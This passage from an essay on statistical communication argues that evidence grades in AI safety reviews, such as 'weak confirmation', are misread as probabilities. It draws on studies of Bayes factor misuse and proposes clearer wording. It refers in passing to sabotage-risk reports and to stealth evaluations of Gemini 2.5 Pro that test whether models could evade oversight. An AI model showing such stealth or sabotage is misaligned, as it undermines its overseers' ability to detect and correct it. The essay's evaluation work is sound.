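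Such a drop isn't always a mistake. The reader may have started at 80% because they expected DeepMind to have strong tests. Learning that the tests are weak removes that reason, so they can fairly believe the claim less. But this corrects their prior. Someone who had no expectations about the tests, and who trusts the grade, should become slightly more confident.

### Researchers who misread Bayes factors

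Psychologists increasingly report Bayes factors, the averaged likelihood ratios that Jeffreys graded, so their papers show whether people who use such measures interpret them correctly. *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor* (Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro, 2022) examined 73 published papers. Three described the Bayes factor as posterior odds, and 13 (18%) interpreted their results as if it were. One paper reported a Bayes factor of 5.88 in favour of no correlation between two variables, and concluded that no correlation was about six times more likely than a correlation.

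Wong's team then surveyed 108 researchers, most of whom they had found through papers on Bayesian testing. Participants read about an invented trial in which drug B had a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of an effect. The survey asked whether the drug was therefore 20 times more likely to have an effect than to have none. This doesn't follow, because the trial's description gave no prior odds. Even so, 22 of 35 psychology researchers said it was true, as did 23 of 57 experts in methodology or statistics and 3 of 16 researchers from other fields, though the last group is too small to prove much.

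Some of those who answered "true" may have assumed that both hypotheses started at 50%, which would make their answer correct. Wong and colleagues reply that this assumption also needs justification. The survey had a completion rate of only 19%, and the people most interested in Bayes factors were probably the most likely to take part. If so, the error may be more common among researchers in general than among the respondents.

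Tendeiro, Kiers and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research*, extended the literature study to 167 articles, including the original 73. They found that 22 articles described the Bayes factor as posterior odds and 34 used it that way. Nine did both, so 47 articles, or 28%, made the mistake. Of the 167 articles, 62% presented the evidence as support for one hypothesis without mentioning what it had been compared with.

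Tendeiro's team suggest several reasons why researchers mistake Bayes factors for posterior probabilities. Some may not know the basics, and some may silently assume equal priors. Introductions to Bayesian statistics also tend to advertise that it gives the probability of a hypothesis, which posterior probabilities do but Bayes factors do not. Finally, researchers may want a probability for their hypothesis, have only a Bayes factor, and persuade themselves that it is good enough. The first two problems call for better explanations, but the last would remain even if every reader understood what a Bayes factor is.

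The same paper gives an example in which "moderate" evidence for a claim leaves it less likely than not. Tendeiro's team compared American undergraduates with other Western adults on a questionnaire about vulnerability to depression. The Bayes factor was 3.7 in favour of no difference, which is "moderate" on one common scale. Someone who was 50% sure that there was no difference should now be 79% sure. But someone who was 80% sure there was a difference should still be 52% sure there is one.

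### Similar words for different things

The grades also share words with other well-known scales, and people who know those scales read the grades the same way out of habit. Many medical panels use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence behind their recommendations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own wording for climate science. In AI, Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them describe how large a risk is.

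| Wording | What it grades |
|---|---|
| "Weak confirmation" (DeepMind review) | How much more expected the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false |
| "Low certainty" (GRADE) | How sure a panel is that a treatment's true effect is close to the estimate |
| "Low confidence" (IPCC) | How sound a finding is, judging by the evidence and how far it agrees |
| "Unlikely" (IPCC) | The probability of an outcome, in this case 0% to 33% |
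| "Low risk" (Anthropic and METR) | How large the danger is |

GRADE is probably the most misleading of these for a reader of safety reviews, because it also has a "moderate" rating. A GRADE panel rates a body of studies, lowering the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too little data. "Moderate certainty" means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. GRADE's plain-language guidance therefore lets a panel with moderate-certainty evidence write that a treatment "probably" reduces deaths. A doctor who takes "moderate confirmation that the model lacks the ability" to mean "the model probably lacks the ability" is applying a rule that works in medicine.

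The IPCC uses separate terms for confidence and probability. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", while the probability terms include "likely", which means at least 66%, and "very likely", which means at least 90%. The IPCC instructs its authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. If a safety review uses only one set of terms, readers have to guess whether they express confidence or probability.

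The grades in Anthropic's risk reports measure danger rather than support for a safety claim, so a higher grade is worse. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses "very low but not negligible" to describe the risk that the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

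Readers need a reviewer's verdict on the risk as well as its verdict on the evidence. In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR had other reasons to agree, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Readers might have thought METR considered the model dangerous if it had published only its verdict on the evidence, and Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its argument if METR had published only its verdict on the risk.

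An earlier review, from March 2026, has the same structure. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy is to name both the claim and the counterclaim in the sentence that gives the grade. "Weak confirmation that the model lacks the ability" names only the claim. A reviewer can instead write that the results are slightly more probable if the model lacks the ability than if it has it, which makes clear that the probabilities apply to the results rather than to the claim.

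A statement of support can name both alternatives and still be mistaken for a probability. *Communicating uncertainty*, from LRCFS, a forensic science centre at the University of Dundee, gives a sample sentence in which fibres provide 50 times more support for an activity in the living room than in the bedroom. A reader could easily take this to mean that the activity was 50 times more likely to have been in the living room. It would be safer to say that the fibres are 50 times more probable if the activity took place in the living room than if it took place in the bedroom.

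The argument for this wording is logical rather than experimental. None of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed tested verbal statements of this kind, only statements about the degree of support. Still, the wording is only a few words longer, and it makes reviewers state what they compared the claim with.

There is better evidence for giving a number beside the word, at least for reducing the weak evidence effect. In Martire's 2014 study, showing people the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges cut the share of participants who showed the effect from 64% to 32%. With a number alone, the share was 13%. Showing the scale brought people's use of the evidence no closer to Bayes' theorem than a number alone did.

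Numbers have drawbacks too. A likelihood ratio of 10 is easy to repeat as odds of 10 to 1, whereas "moderate" isn't. Readers may also miss the differences that matter most in safety reviews. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, ratios of 5 and 55 convinced people about equally, as did ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort likelihood ratios into small and large, divided somewhere between 100 and 450. If that is right, most jurors would treat ratios of 2 and 20 alike, although a ratio of 2 raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 67% and a ratio of 20 raises it to 95%. Failed tests of an AI model will rarely support a claim about deployment with a ratio above 100, so people would treat nearly all such evidence as "small".

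A table of posteriors for several priors lets readers look up the answer instead of calculating it, but the chart Nance and Morris tested did not reduce the prosecutor's fallacy. Of the participants given the chart, which converted prior probabilities into posterior ones, 9% committed the fallacy, compared with 8% of those given only the likelihood ratio. Explaining the ratio did little better in the 2025 study by Thompson and colleagues. The fallacy rate was 13% with an explanation and 17% without, and 3% of people used the ratio correctly with an explanation, compared with 0.7% without. The researchers did not consider either difference convincing.

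A table may do more for people who read safety cases, since they can study it and discuss it with colleagues. It also shows the effect of the prior. A reader who sees the same evidence lead to 14%, 60% and 93% under different priors can't easily mistake the grade for a probability. I would include a table for this reason.

The most useful remedy is probably to state separately how probable the claim is overall. Wong's team suggest that posterior odds may be what researchers wanted all along, yet only five of the 73 papers in their study gave the posterior probability of a hypothesis. Readers who need a probability and don't find one will use the closest substitute. None of these experiments tested whether a separate statement prevents the error, but METR's reviews show that providing one is practical.

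Reviewers may not want to give such a probability, because it commits them to a prior. The DeepMind reviewers recommend asking the developer how confident it is in the top claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, they would form their own view of the weakest parts before asking. Reviewers who have no overall view can say so, so that readers don't mistake the grade for one.

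### A finding rewritten

With these remedies, the DeepMind review's finding about stealth in deployment might read:

> Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the five stealth tasks are slightly more probable if the model lacks top human-level stealth in deployment than if it has such stealth (weak confirmation, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5 to 3). This grade is not the probability that the model lacks such stealth. That probability also depends on other evidence, and we have not estimated it.

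The range is invented, since the reviewers published no ratios, and a team that couldn't defend one could leave it out. A small table would follow:

| Probability before these results that the model lacks the ability | Probability after them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% to 25% |
| 50% | 60% to 75% |
| 90% | 93% to 96% |

The probability rises in every row, which should help readers who would otherwise take "weak" as a point against the claim. The rows also differ from one another by far more than the width of each range, so for this evidence a disagreement about the prior matters more than a disagreement about whether the ratio is 1.5 or 3.

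The rewritten finding is longer than the original, so people who summarise reviews will shorten it. In their list of findings, the DeepMind reviewers say only that the evaluation evidence provides "weak confirmation of claims", without repeating their warning that the grades are not probabilities. Reviewers should write the short version themselves, in words that are hard to misread: "These test results would be only somewhat less likely if the model did have top human-level stealth in deployment."
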